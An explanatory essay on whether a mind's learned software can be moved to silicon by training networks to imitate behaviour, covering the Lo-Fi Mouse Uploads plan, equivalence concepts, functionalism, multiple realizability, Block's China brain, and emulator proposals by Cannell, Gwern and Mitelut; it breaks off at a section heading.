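# Can a mind's learned software be reproduced on another substrate by imitation?

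## What it means for two systems to do the same thing

A brain is living tissue and a computer is mostly silicon, but both take in signals, change their internal state and send out signals. Most plans for moving a mind from a brain to a computer start by mapping the neurons and their connections and then rebuild them in software. A rival proposal skips most of the anatomy. It would record what a brain takes in and what the person then does, and train a program to predict the person's behavior from the brain's inputs. In learning to do so, the program may come to contain what the brain had learned.

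In 2023 a workshop group that included the researcher Jacob Cannell and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern sketched a way to copy a mouse by imitation. The Foresight Institute (2023), a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, summarised the plan under the name "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads". Cameras and microphones would record the mouse's whole life, and engineers would then fit an artificial neural network to the recordings. Such a network is a program built from many simple units, joined by adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training it means giving it an input, comparing its output with the correct one (here, what the mouse actually did), adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this many times. (When the correct outputs come from another network, engineers call this distillation.) With help from a scan of the mouse's neural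 connections, the group hoped to reach "functional equivalence" between a virtual twin and the physical mouse. The copy would be "lo-fi" because it does without a full model of the neurons. The group produced only a plan, which assumed that a good enough AI model exists.

"Functional equivalence" can mean several things. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) use the example of sorting a list of names to explain a distinction between function, program and substrate, which they take from the neuroscientist David Marr. The function is which output goes with each input, in this case an alphabetical list for each jumbled one. The program is the procedure for producing that output. One program compares neighbouring names and swaps any pair in the wrong order until no such pair remains, while another computes the same function by splitting the list, sorting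 the halves and merging them. The substrate is the physical material that carries out the program, and either program can run on a laptop or be followed by a person with a box of index cards.

By analogy with a computer, a mouse's learned software is whatever it has learned (knowledge, skills, habits, dispositions), as distinct from the tissue that holds it. The analogy is slightly imperfect because a brain learns by altering its own connections, so nobody can remove the software and leave the hardware as it was.

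### Three claims

The upload proposal needs three things to be true.

- **The substrate claim:** the function that a brain carries out can also run on other matter, such as silicon.
- **The recovery claim:** training on a brain's recorded inputs and outputs can recover that function.
- **The sufficiency claim:** whatever has the function has the mind. If the original had conscious experience, meaning that there was something it was like, from the inside, to be that animal, then the copy has it too.

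Showing that one of these claims is true does not establish the others, though people often argue for one and assume the rest. A silicon mouse built neuron by neuron from a perfect map would confirm the substrate claim without any training on behaviour. A trained network might predict every twitch of a mouse's whiskers yet have no subjective experience, in which case recovery would have succeeded and sufficiency would be false.

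Whether a copy of a person would be the same person as the original is a question of identity, not function. None of the three claims depends on the answer, since two copies made from one recording could both have the function and would still be distinct from each other.

### What Turing's universal machine shows

A theorem supports the substrate claim, at least for one class of machines. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a "universal" computing machine, which can reproduce the behaviour of any other machine of the same general type by following a stored list of instructions that describes it.

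Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the idea with a wheel that makes a third of a turn each second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. A table that gives the next position for each present position and lever setting describes the device completely, and a digital computer that holds the table can work out what the lamp will do at each step. The same is true of every discrete-state machine, meaning one that jumps between clearly separate states, even if it has an enormous number of them. Turing put the number for the computer then running at Manchester at about 2 to the power 165,000.

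For a computer to mimic other machines, Turing required enough storage, enough speed and a new program for each machine. None of these conditions concerns what the computer is made of. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design he never completed, would have stored its numbers on wheels and cards, and it too was universal. Turing concluded that the use of electricity in both brains and computers "cannot be of theoretical importance".

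A brain, however, is not obviously a discrete-state machine. Turing wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not" one, because a small error about how large one nerve impulse is may make a large difference to the next. He therefore relaxed the standard. An analogue calculating machine asked for the value of π might type 3.13 or 3.15, and a digital computer could not predict which. But the computer could choose among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. By this standard, a copied mouse has to do the right sort of thing with the right frequency. This is weaker than exact agreement, but a real mouse put in the same situation twice would not behave exactly the same way either.

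According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis concerns what a human being can calculate by rote with pencil and paper. It does not imply that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, though the philosopher John Searle, for one, took this to follow trivially. Whether a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy is a separate question that depends on the laws of physics, and it is still open. The qualification about accuracy matters because the quantities in a continuous system can take any real value, whereas a Turing machine handles only the computable ones. Some equations of ordinary physics, such as the wave equation in three dimensions, can even lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour no Turing machine can approximate, although nobody knows whether those starting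 conditions can occur in nature. This is thin evidence that neurons behave this way. But it does mean that the substrate claim, when applied to a brain, depends on physics and biology and is less certain than the theorem.

Universality also doesn't help us recover a machine's table from its behaviour, because a universal machine needs that table in its store before it can imitate the machine. Turing knew how hard it can be to work out the table from outside. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. A brain may be less opaque than that program, and animals are predictable in many ways, but his example rules out a general argument that enough output will always reveal the program.

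### Three machines that tell odd from even

Suppose a machine receives a 1 (a signal) or a 0 (no signal) every second and must report whether the number of signals so far is odd or even. Here are three ways to build it.

The switch has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", flips at every 1, stays put at every 0, and reports its state. The counter has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and counts 1s modulo 4. Each 1 moves it on by one, and from 3 it goes back to 0. It reports "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. The lookup table is a stored list that pairs every string of 0s and 1s up to length 10, including the empty string, with the correct report. Given the whole string so far, it returns the matching entry without counting. The list has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 entries.

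| Signals so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the switch | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |
| State of the counter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Report from either | even | odd | even | odd | even | odd |

The outputs of the switch and the counter will always match. Each signal moves the counter between an even-numbered state and an odd-numbered one, including when it jumps from 3 to 0. The two systems are therefore input-output equivalent, meaning they produce the same outputs for every possible history of inputs.

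Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define this for any deterministic machine that moves in steps. Write δ\*(x, w) for the state the machine reaches if it starts in state x and receives the input history w, and o for the rule that turns a state into an output. Two states x and y are equivalent when

o(δ\*(x, w)) = o(δ\*(y, w)) for every w,

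in other words when no possible future would draw different answers from them. Two machines are equivalent when their starting states pass the same test. Inside the counter, 0 and 2 are equivalent, and so are 1 and 3. Merge each pair and what remains is the switch. Kanai and Ma's theorem is that any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour reduce, in this way, to the same merged machine.

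So the counter holds a distinction that no output reveals, because an observer could wait forever without being able to tell its 0 from its 2. With Turing's wheel, waiting is enough. Two of its three positions are dark, but the lamp lights after one click from one of them and after two clicks from the other, so an observer who waits will learn which it was. The counter's hidden distinction limits the recovery claim. Someone who had only the counter's reports, even an endless supply of them, could work out the switch but would have no grounds for adding the two extra states.

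How much imitation can recover depends on which outputs are included. If the counter also rang a bell whenever it returned to 0, an observer could detect the distinction that was hidden before. Similarly, a recording of a mouse's movements leaves out its heart rate and hormones, so a network can be equivalent to the mouse on the recorded outputs and wrong about the rest.

Mechanistic equivalence is a stricter kind of sameness. It requires that two systems also have matching internal states, which affect one another in the same way, including when somebody interferes with them. The switch and the counter don't meet this requirement, because the switch has two states and the counter has four. Interfering with them shows the difference. Knocking the switch into its other state reverses every later report, and so does pushing the counter from 0 to 1. Pushing the counter from 0 to 2 leaves its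 state different from then on but never changes its reports, and no change to the switch corresponds to that. A copy of the switch in brass or silicon would be mechanistically equivalent to the original.

The table fails in both respects. Up to length 10 it is faultless. At the eleventh second there are 2,048 possible strings and it has an entry for none of them. More entries only postpone the trouble, at a price: a table for strings up to length 100 needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Nor does it respond to interference as the switch does. Alter one entry and one answer changes, while the other 2,046 stay as they were, because no part of the table keeps track of odd and even. (Philosophers have used giant tables of this sort to argue about whether behaviour is enough for a mind.)

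A record of a life covers far less than the table does. Kanai and Ma describe a "trace player", which stores the outputs for one input history and plays them back. The cameras in the upload plan collect one such trace, because a mouse has only one life. Input-output equivalence concerns all the histories the mouse might have had. Training therefore has to produce a rule from this one trace that also holds for the other histories, just as the switch's rule, unlike the table's list, holds at the eleventh second.

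Trained networks show the same gap between behaviour and mechanism. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks on this running-parity task, and all 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of chosen units with the activity that a different string would have caused, and checked whether the network gave the answer for that string. The smallest set of units that could transfer the answer in this way differed in size between networks. In one network, it shrank from four units to three during training, with accuracy at 100 per cent before and after the change.

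He and colleagues also built two matched systems, a network of four noisy units with feedback loops and a chain in which signals run only forwards. At a fixed delay between input and output, both follow identical laws, so an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell them apart, however many trials they run. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

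Inspecting a system's internals does not guarantee a unique account of what it computes, though. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several different circuits that reproduce one network's behaviour, and several algorithms that align equally well with its internal states.

### Simulation and emulation

A simulation is a process whose states people use to represent the states of another process. In a weather model, numbers stand for pressure and temperature. An emulation must also reproduce the other system's relevant behaviour by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, by the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, gives the example of programs that let a modern computer run unmodified software for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. These programs recreate the old machine's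 instruction set and timing but not the voltages in its chips, so they match its mechanism at one level but not at the level below.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" more narrowly, for a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes. Its example is a language model trained on one person's diary, which may reproduce the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely generate a plausible but made-up answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

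For the same reason, the Carboncopies Foundation argues that correct behaviour cannot validate a brain emulation. A display fed from a list of times shows the right time, just as a clock does, and you can only tell them apart by inspecting the mechanism.

A lo-fi upload falls between simulation and emulation. If engineers trained it on behaviour alone, it would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, unless training happened to reproduce how the brain itself works. The scan in the mouse plan brings the upload closer to emulation, and how much closer depends on how much of the animal's wiring the network keeps.

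## The view that a mind is its organisation, whatever it is made of

Functionalism is the main philosophical reason for thinking that a mind could run on silicon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as the view that something is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. That role consists of what causes the state, which other states it leads to, and what the creature does as a result.

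In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block used a drinks machine to show how a role can define a state. The machine sells a Coke for ten cents and takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A nickel goes in | No output; go to state 2 | A Coke; go to state 1 |
| A dime goes in | A Coke; stay in state 1 | A Coke and a nickel; go to state 1 |

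Anything with the right connections to coins, drinks and state 1 can serve as state 2, whether it is a lever's position or an electric charge. Functionalists claim that wanting something is a state of this general sort in a vastly larger table, though none of them thinks that this machine wants a coin.

Such a definition need not contain any mental words. Suppose our whole theory of pain were that skin damage causes pain, that pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and that worry causes a wrinkled brow. Then x is in pain if and only if there are two states, P and Q, such that

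- skin damage causes P,
- P causes "ouch" and also causes Q,
- Q causes a wrinkled brow, and
- x is in P.

The behaviourists, who came before the functionalists, defined mental states by inputs and outputs alone. Functionalists also require the right inner states between input and output, so they can deny that something has a mind even if it behaves faultlessly. On this view, someone who wants to copy a mind by imitation needs a further argument that reproducing the behaviour will also reproduce the inner states.

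### Putnam's argument

In the 1960s the main rival to this view was the identity theory, which held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, much as the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its moving molecules. Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), agreed that the theory could be true and that the meanings of words could not settle whether it was. He thought it was unlikely to be true, for the following reasons.

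1. If pain is one physical-chemical state of the brain, every creature that feels pain must be able to get into that state. That includes mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any alien that can suffer.
2. No physically possible creature that is incapable of pain may be able to get into it.
3. The brains of these animals differ a great deal, so they are unlikely to share such a state.
4. The identity theory covers every psychological state. If mammals and octopuses share even one, such as hunger, and it is physically different in the two, the theory is false.

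Putnam conceded that the octopus and the mammal had evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, and that the same might conceivably have happened with pain. But he thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one mental state they share would turn out to be physically different in the two animals. An identity theorist could reply that pain is "either this state or that one", but Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc.

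He also argued for his own view from animal behaviour. We call an animal thirsty because it seeks water and stops when it has drunk enough. When two animals behave alike in this way, we have some reason to think their inner states are organised alike, but much less reason to think those states are physically alike. So he proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, definable by a table like the drinks machine's but with probabilities in it. The organism would need preferences, some ability to learn, and sensors that detect damage.

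Multiple realizability is the philosophical claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. If it is true, pain is not identical to any single kind of brain state, but it does not follow that pain can occur in silicon. A mental state that can occur in both a mammal's brain and an octopus's has at least two possible realizations, both in living tissue. Uploading would require a realization in silicon, which nobody has yet observed.

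### Kinds that physics does not recognise

Jerry Fodor (1974) extended the argument to the "special sciences", meaning every science apart from basic physics. Economists have laws about monetary exchange, which can consist of handing over strings of wampum (shell beads), handing over dollar bills or signing a cheque (quoted in Elffers, 2019, *Linguistics as a "special science"*). Each exchange is a physical event, but no category in physics covers all of these events and nothing else. To reduce economics to physics, somebody would have to replace "monetary exchange" in every law with an enormous list of physical alternatives, and the result would not look like a law of physics. Fodor expected the same to be true of psychology.

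The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw, knows and wants can predict that the next digit will almost certainly be another 1, because 911 is the emergency number. Somebody who tracked only neurons and muscles would miss this, since people can learn the number, notice a crash and press a key in indefinitely many physical ways.

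Jaegwon Kim argued that multiple realizability creates a dilemma for the people who relied on it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes it, they must either deny that mental types are genuine properties that make a causal difference, or identify them with physical types after all. Kim reasoned that sciences sort things by their causal powers, and that each instance of pain has exactly the powers of the physical state that realises it. If octopus pain and human pain are physically very different, their powers differ too, and "pain" covers two kinds of thing. That leaves only local identities between pain and physical types, one for humans and another for octopuses.

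A functionalist can answer that the prediction about the pedestrian is a good one whatever the neurons are doing. If we had made the pedestrian believe that the number was 999, the pedestrian would have pressed a different next key, and on a widely held account of causation this is enough to make the belief a cause. Similarly, temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid, and even a vacuum can have a temperature, yet physicists treat it as a legitimate quantity. I think this answers the first half of Kim's dilemma but not the second, because each of those temperatures has its own local physical account.

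The dilemma matters less to someone building a copy than to someone classifying mental states. If Kim is right, a silicon copy's pain would be a different kind of state from the original's, but the copy would still pull its hand away from a flame. Nobody could assume, however, that the two pains are alike in ways that pain's role doesn't specify.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) attributed the argument's appeal to an uneven comparison. Philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so that a human and an octopus both count as hungry, but describe brains finely, so that their brains count as different. The mismatch mostly disappears when both are described at the same level of detail. Octopus hunger differs from human hunger in details such as what the animal seeks and how it seeks it, and the two brains have a good deal in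 common when described coarsely.

Neuroscientists rely on these common features. Korbinian Brodmann, who divided the human cortex into 47 areas early in the twentieth century, studied 55 species and used the same numbers for what he took to be matching areas in each. Researchers who scan human brains average the results over many people, and Bechtel and Mundale point out that no pattern would remain after averaging if each brain performed the task differently.

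Sungsu Kim, in *Testing Multiple Realizability*, replied that this is the wrong sort of evidence. Humans and monkeys inherited their similar brain areas from a common ancestor, so the similarity is not evidence about whether a different arrangement could have done the same work. Useful evidence comes from abilities that evolved separately. The philosopher Carrie Figdor, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, added that scans often show different brain areas at work when different people do the same task, or when one person repeats it. Neuroscientists call this "degeneracy".

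The charge of uneven comparison weakens Putnam's inference from the variety of animals, but it has little bearing on computers, because Bechtel and Mundale limited their conclusion to organic life. They also did not think that rejecting multiple realizability required rejecting functionalism, since researchers cannot identify brain areas without asking what those areas do.

### Corkscrews and rewired ferrets

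In their 2016 book on multiple realization, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro asked for stricter evidence. They count two systems as an example only if the systems perform the same function in relevantly different ways. The simple eye and the compound eye qualify, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not, because both metals are rigid and the two corkscrews pull corks in the same way.

They then applied the test to an experiment in which researchers rerouted nerve fibres in developing ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, apparently an example of vision in a new kind of tissue, but they saw worse than normal ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro denied that the function was the same. They concluded that real cases of the same function in different materials are rare.

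Defenders of multiple realization have two main replies. Ken Aizawa pointed to cases in which one change in a mechanism offsets another, so different parts produce exactly the same result. Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that living things keep functioning while their parts change all the time, and that a test that excludes many such cases may miss something important about biology.

If an engineer faithfully rebuilt a brain's mechanism in silicon, the copy would fail Polger and Shapiro's test for multiple realization because it would work in the same way as the original, but the mind would still have moved to a new material. The rarity of multiple realization in their sense is therefore not evidence against the substrate claim. It is a reason to doubt that a network with a quite different mechanism will have the same mental states.

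In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, Polger and Shapiro (2023) make an objection that does apply to silicon. They argue that the common inference from "thinking is computing and computation is abstract" to "thinking can happen in anything" relies on confusing two meanings of "abstract". A mathematical object, such as a Turing machine with endless memory, is abstract because it is not physical, whereas a description of a brain is abstract when it leaves out details. Leaving out details does not show that the brain could work without them. Physicists describe a ball rolling down a slope without mentioning what it is made of, and nobody draws conclusions about the nature of balls from that omission. A functionalist can accept this and say that we have to find out case by case whether a brain's omitted details matter.

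### How much of the chemistry belongs to the role

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) accepts the functionalist view that roles define mental states, but denies that many materials could fill the roles a brain fills. She thinks a great many of the brain's physical details matter. Neurons do more than send all-or-nothing electrical pulses to their neighbours. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through tissue and affects cells that have no direct connection to its source. Astrocytes, another type of brain cell, regulate the junctions between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control startle responses. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals, so the brain's fuel supply and its information processing overlap.

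A part that replaced a neuron would have to respond to all of this, and change itself in response, at the right speed. A universal machine could in theory calculate the effects instead, but Cao notes that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a lot of computing. Enough inefficiency of this sort could make a whole brain impossible to simulate in the time and space available.

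The functionalist's best reply is that a mental state's role may not depend on such fine physical detail. William Lycan thought it implausible that mental states belong at a level as specific as neuroanatomy. Chirimuuta compares a brain's functional patterns to the shape of a tornado, which persists while the air in it changes, and which nobody could see by following single molecules. If nitric oxide matters only because it makes nearby neurons more or less active, a program can represent its concentration with a number and need not simulate the gas. Cao's point about the resources required is serious only if such shortcuts lose something the mind depends on. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing narrow abilities under restricted conditions, where artificial networks have had striking successes. She has doubts about reproducing all of an animal's mental states in ordinary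 life, which the mouse upload is meant to do.

### Why the level of detail decides the matter

Cao and Lycan disagree about how finely to describe a role, and the level of detail largely determines how many materials can fill it. For instance, the switch can replace the counter only if the counter's role is just to give the right reports. For pain, the choices are roughly as follows.

| Level at which we describe pain | What a copy has to match | What might qualify |
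|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Damage leads to distress and cries | Very simple machines |
| Scientific psychology | Effects on attention, memory and learning | A suitable program on many kinds of hardware |
| Cells and circuits | The effect of each neuron on the others | An electronic model of the whole network |
| Molecules | The effect of each chemical on each cell | Perhaps only something close to living tissue |

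Block argued that functionalists cannot find the right level of detail for defining mental states. Coarse definitions are too "liberal" and attribute minds to things that have none. The toy definition of pain above, for example, is true of a box with artificial skin, a movable brow and a tape recording of "ouch". More detailed definitions become "chauvinist" and deny minds to creatures that have them. Suppose we met Martians who traded with us and enjoyed our films, but whose psychology relied on memory where ours relies on calculation. A definition based on the details of human psychology would imply that they had no thoughts, which would be absurd.

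The same problem affects inputs and outputs. If outputs have to be movements of arms and legs, an intelligent snake is ruled out. If anything may count as an output, then a rich enough eccentric could arrange Bolivia's economy so that its credits and debits had the same structure as a person's mental states. (A related charge, that under a loose enough description everything computes everything, goes further still.)

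Experiments can help to find the level of detail a copy needs to preserve abilities such as memory. Researchers can change one detail of an animal's brain, leave the rest alone and see whether the animal still remembers. If it does, a copy may be able to omit that detail. This is harder for conscious experience, because researchers can observe only behaviour.

### The China brain

Block's best-known objection concerns a system that has the right organisation but is made of something very strange. He first imagined a human-looking body with a crowd of tiny men in its head. A card on the wall shows the system's current state, and lights show its inputs. Each man has one job. When the card shows G and light 17 comes on, for instance, a particular man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together the men carry out the machine table that describes you.

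Block then enlarged the thought experiment. The government of China gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio and one such job. Satellites display the current state to everyone, and the radios connect the population to an artificial body. For one hour, the nation has your functional organisation. If functionalism is true, it also has your mental states, including your pains. Block thought there was at least an initial doubt about whether it had any mental states, and especially about whether there was anything it was like to be that system.

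He considered several objections. One is that an hour is too short for the system to have the organisation of a person. He answered that organisation depends on what a system *would* do with other inputs, and for an hour the system could be disposed to respond to them as a person would. Another is that the nation would be far too slow. He answered that we might meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography, and their slowness would not show that they were mindless.

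Putnam had already tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that a creature that feels pain cannot be made of parts that have the same kind of organisation themselves. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block replied by imagining tiny aliens who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. If you ate food made of these spaceships for years, your body would eventually be made of them, and you would presumably still feel pain.

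A functionalist can also say that the nation would have a mind, however odd that sounds, and Daniel Dennett does. It is not obvious that brain tissue could have feelings either. Block accepted that no physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of experience, but he argued that we know brains can have experiences because we have brains and experiences ourselves, while we have no such knowledge about the nation. He added that the nation's screams would not be good evidence of pain, since the best explanation of them is that somebody designed the system to mimic us. That point applies directly to a network trained to imitate a person. It undermines the evidence from the copy's behaviour, though it does not show that the copy feels nothing.

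The numbers in the story are less convincing. Block guessed that a billion people might be enough, with one line of the table each. But thirty on-off switches can be set in more than a billion ways, and a brain has far more than thirty parts, so no population could carry out a person's table in that form. Block said that his argument needed the case to be possible only in principle, not under the laws of nature. Cao rejects imaginary cases of this kind because, she says, philosophers misdescribe them as having the right organisation when nothing built that way could have it. This defends functionalism, but the more detail she puts into the role to exclude a strange system, the harder it becomes for a computer to qualify.

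### Thinking and conscious experience

Block thought the nation raised more doubt about some mental states, such as feelings, than about others, such as memory. Suppose a system matches human psychology at the level of scientific theory, and one of its workers stores a sentence where the rest of the system can find and use it. We have good reason to say the system remembers something, because storing and using information like this may be all that remembering is. We have no comparable reason to say it feels anything.

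He supported the distinction with an example of identical twins. One receives lenses at birth that swap the appearance of red and green. Both grow up calling grass green and fire engines red, and by the age of 21 they are functionally equivalent, but grass may look to one the way fire engines look to the other. Beliefs do not seem to allow such a swap. If one person believes that the shop is open and the bank is shut, and another believes the reverse, they will eventually walk in different directions.

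Someone can be a functionalist about thinking without being one about experience. Even functionalism about thinking applies only to the part of a mental state that does not depend on the past or the surroundings. An exact duplicate of you made this morning would seem to remember your childhood but would not actually remember it, because it did not live through it. An upload would likewise have the original's knowledge and memories only in this restricted sense.

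Block reports that Dennett tried to close the gap by saying that the contents of consciousness are nothing more than judgements. If that is right, a system that makes all your judgements has all your experiences. Block thought this left out experience itself. He suggested that a pain might have two components, a felt quality and a functional role, and mentioned patients who said after a frontal lobotomy that they still had pains but that the pains no longer bothered them.

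If functionalism is true of belief but not of feeling, a functional copy of you could be wrong about being in pain. When you have a headache, you believe that you have one, so the copy would believe that it had one too. If the copy has no feelings, its belief is false. Many philosophers have held that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. Block was prepared to say that somebody could, but added that if he was mistaken about this, the copy did not really have the belief, and functionalism would be false of belief as well.

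## The view that a mind can be learned from what it does

Jacob Cannell, one of the people behind the mouse plan, argues that a network trained to copy a mind's behaviour can also recover some of the mind's inner organisation. What a system does depends on both its inputs and its structure, so a large record of its inputs and outputs contains indirect information about that structure, which the network can learn. The inputs have to be varied enough to be informative, and Cannell does not claim that the network recovers everything.

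The machines that tell odd from even show how this could work. A network with room for 2,047 separate answers could memorise the lookup table, but one with room for only fifty would need a rule to predict every report. The simplest rule is to keep track of whether the count is odd or even, and a network that did this would also be right about strings longer than any in its training data. But it might have the counter's states instead of the switch's, which is one reason to claim only partial recovery.

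Cannell thinks engineers already do this with human vision when they train networks on huge collections of pictures that people have described in words. Those descriptions are outputs of human visual systems, so a network that learns to produce them has partly copied human vision without anyone recording neural activity. *Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* (emulated minds) argues similarly that because language models trained on text are fairly humanlike despite an architecture unlike the brain's, neural networks seem flexible enough to carry out humanlike thinking. Both examples are good evidence that imitation can transfer abilities, but weaker evidence that it can copy an individual, because the training data come from millions of people.

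Cannell is also motivated by cost. He argues that nobody will pay for brain emulation if it costs more than building a general AI from scratch, and a full model of the brain's chemistry looks enormously expensive. He thinks details such as the distribution of receptor proteins are many levels below anything that matters for function, but Rosa Cao thinks such details often do matter.

### How the mouse plan would work

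Cannell's version of the plan has five steps.

1. A mouse lives in a laboratory with cameras and sensors on the walls and on the mouse itself.
2. Programmers build a simulated laboratory and a simulated mouse body, which Cannell calls the "mouse matrix".
3. An artificial neural network controls the simulated body. Training adjusts the network until the simulated mouse moves as the real one did. The result is a digital twin, meaning a model of one particular animal.
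4. Engineers scan the brains of mice that have twins and train a second network to predict, from a scan, the numbers inside the matching twin.
5. They combine the two networks so that they can work out a mouse's twin from whatever data they have, whether film, scans or both.

The simulation in the second step has to be differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a slight change to any number in it would change the result. The cameras record where the mouse's paw went, but not the command its brain sent to the muscles. If the simulated paw lands in the wrong place, training has to trace the error back through the simulated muscles and joints to find which of the network's commands to correct.

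The fourth step is the hardest to carry out. A network cannot learn to read scans from a single example, so the project would need many mice, each with a film and a scan. The twins would also have to be comparable, because two twins can do exactly the same thing with their units in a different order. The network that reads scans would then have no single right set of numbers to predict. Training every twin from the same starting point would reduce this problem, though it might not remove it.

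Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes how the group would judge success by giving a two-year-old mouse new tasks and comparing its reactions with those of its model. This is a good test because a model that had only memorised the mouse's past would fail it. The group estimated that the project would cost about $10 million. Workshop participants ranked it sixth of eight projects in a vote, and three others shared the $6,000 available in development grants.

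Some of the recording methods already exist. Justin Wood, at Indiana University, raises chicks from birth in fully controlled visual surroundings and trains AI models on what the chicks saw. His models receive a chick's inputs and learn for themselves, whereas the mouse plan would train a network to copy what one animal did. The neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut, in *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, described a project at New York University that recorded rodents behaving naturally for several weeks. He proposed a "Turing test for agency" to check whether a model's natural behaviour is accurate enough.

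### Brain recordings as extra lessons

Film of an animal shows its brain's activity only indirectly. In *WBE and DRL*, Gwern, another member of the mouse group, describes a middle way between training a network on behaviour alone and scanning a whole brain, in which engineers would use brain recordings as an additional training signal. Gwern credits the idea to a commentator called starspawn0.

Suppose a network is learning to recognise animals in pictures. Normally each picture comes with a one-word label, such as "cat". In Gwern's scheme, volunteers also look at the picture while a scanner records their brain activity, and the network is trained to make its internal activity more like the recordings. Each picture then carries much more information about how people see. Eye movements can help in the same way. A record of where drivers look shows which parts of a road scene matter, so the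 network does not have to learn this from scratch.

Gwern was surprised that this worked at all, having expected that electrical signals from the scalp could add nothing useful to the classification of music or images. But Gwern suspected that a simpler method with more data would usually do better. The aim was to learn what human brains have in common, so the result would not be a copy of any one person.

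*Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*, a later proposal by Gwern, extends the idea to individuals. It uses AUNNs, a kind of neural network Gwern had proposed earlier. The main difficulty is that brain data are patchy. Researchers might record single neurons in one mouse, measure scalp signals in a second and take microscope images of thin slices from a third. They cannot take every measurement from one animal because some of the methods require killing it. Gwern would give each brain region its own module, which would learn to predict the recordings from that region. Together, the modules would have to reproduce measurements of the whole brain, or even a person's IQ score.

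Once this model had learned what brains have in common, engineers would scan only the parts of a person's brain that set that person apart. Gwern expects those parts to be small, since people have almost identical genomes and learn about the same world. What remains is "a few million letters of DNA, a few megabytes of personal history". If this is right, an upload needs far less data than the size of the brain suggests. But the figure for personal history is a guess, and Gwern admits to handwaving about how to train the modules on whole-brain measurements.

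### Emulator theory

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, gives the most formal version of the view. Neuroscientists, he says, usually try to discover three functions. Let x(t) be the activity of the brain's components at time t, usually its individual neurons, and let s(t) be the signals arriving from outside. Then

x(t) = Q(x(t−1), s(t−1))

F_b(x(t)) = observed behaviour

F_c(x(t)) = reported conscious state

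Q gives the brain's next state from its last state and last input. F_b turns that state into behaviour, and F_c turns it into a report of experience. For the odd-even switch, the state x is "even" or "odd", Q is the rule that a signal flips x, and F_b is the rule that the switch outputs x.

Mitelut thinks we can copy the brain without discovering these functions. Researchers would divide it into parcels of any convenient size, record each parcel's activity, w(t), along with the animal's behaviour, and train neural networks to play the same three parts:

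w(t) = R(w(t−1), s(t−1))

E_b(w(t)) = observed behaviour

E_c(w(t)) = reported conscious state

Mitelut calls the result an emulator because it models the brain's activity as well as the behaviour. The parcels could be single neurons or the much larger regions visible in a brain scan. He expects finer recordings to give better emulators, but sees no theoretical reason why enough coarse recordings could not work.

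Coarse data can be enough if the missing detail affects later recordings, as the four-state counter shows. Suppose a recording shows only whether the counter is in its lower half (0 or 1) or its upper half (2 or 3). If it is in the lower half and a signal arrives, it may stay there (from 0 to 1) or leave (from 1 to 2), so no rule R can predict the next recording from the last one. A longer recording solves this problem. The counter can move from the lower half to the upper half only by going from 1 to 2, so anyone who sees it cross knows its exact state from then on. Whether the detail missing from a brain scan also affects later recordings in a way that reveals it is an empirical question.

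#### Does it matter what causes a brain state?

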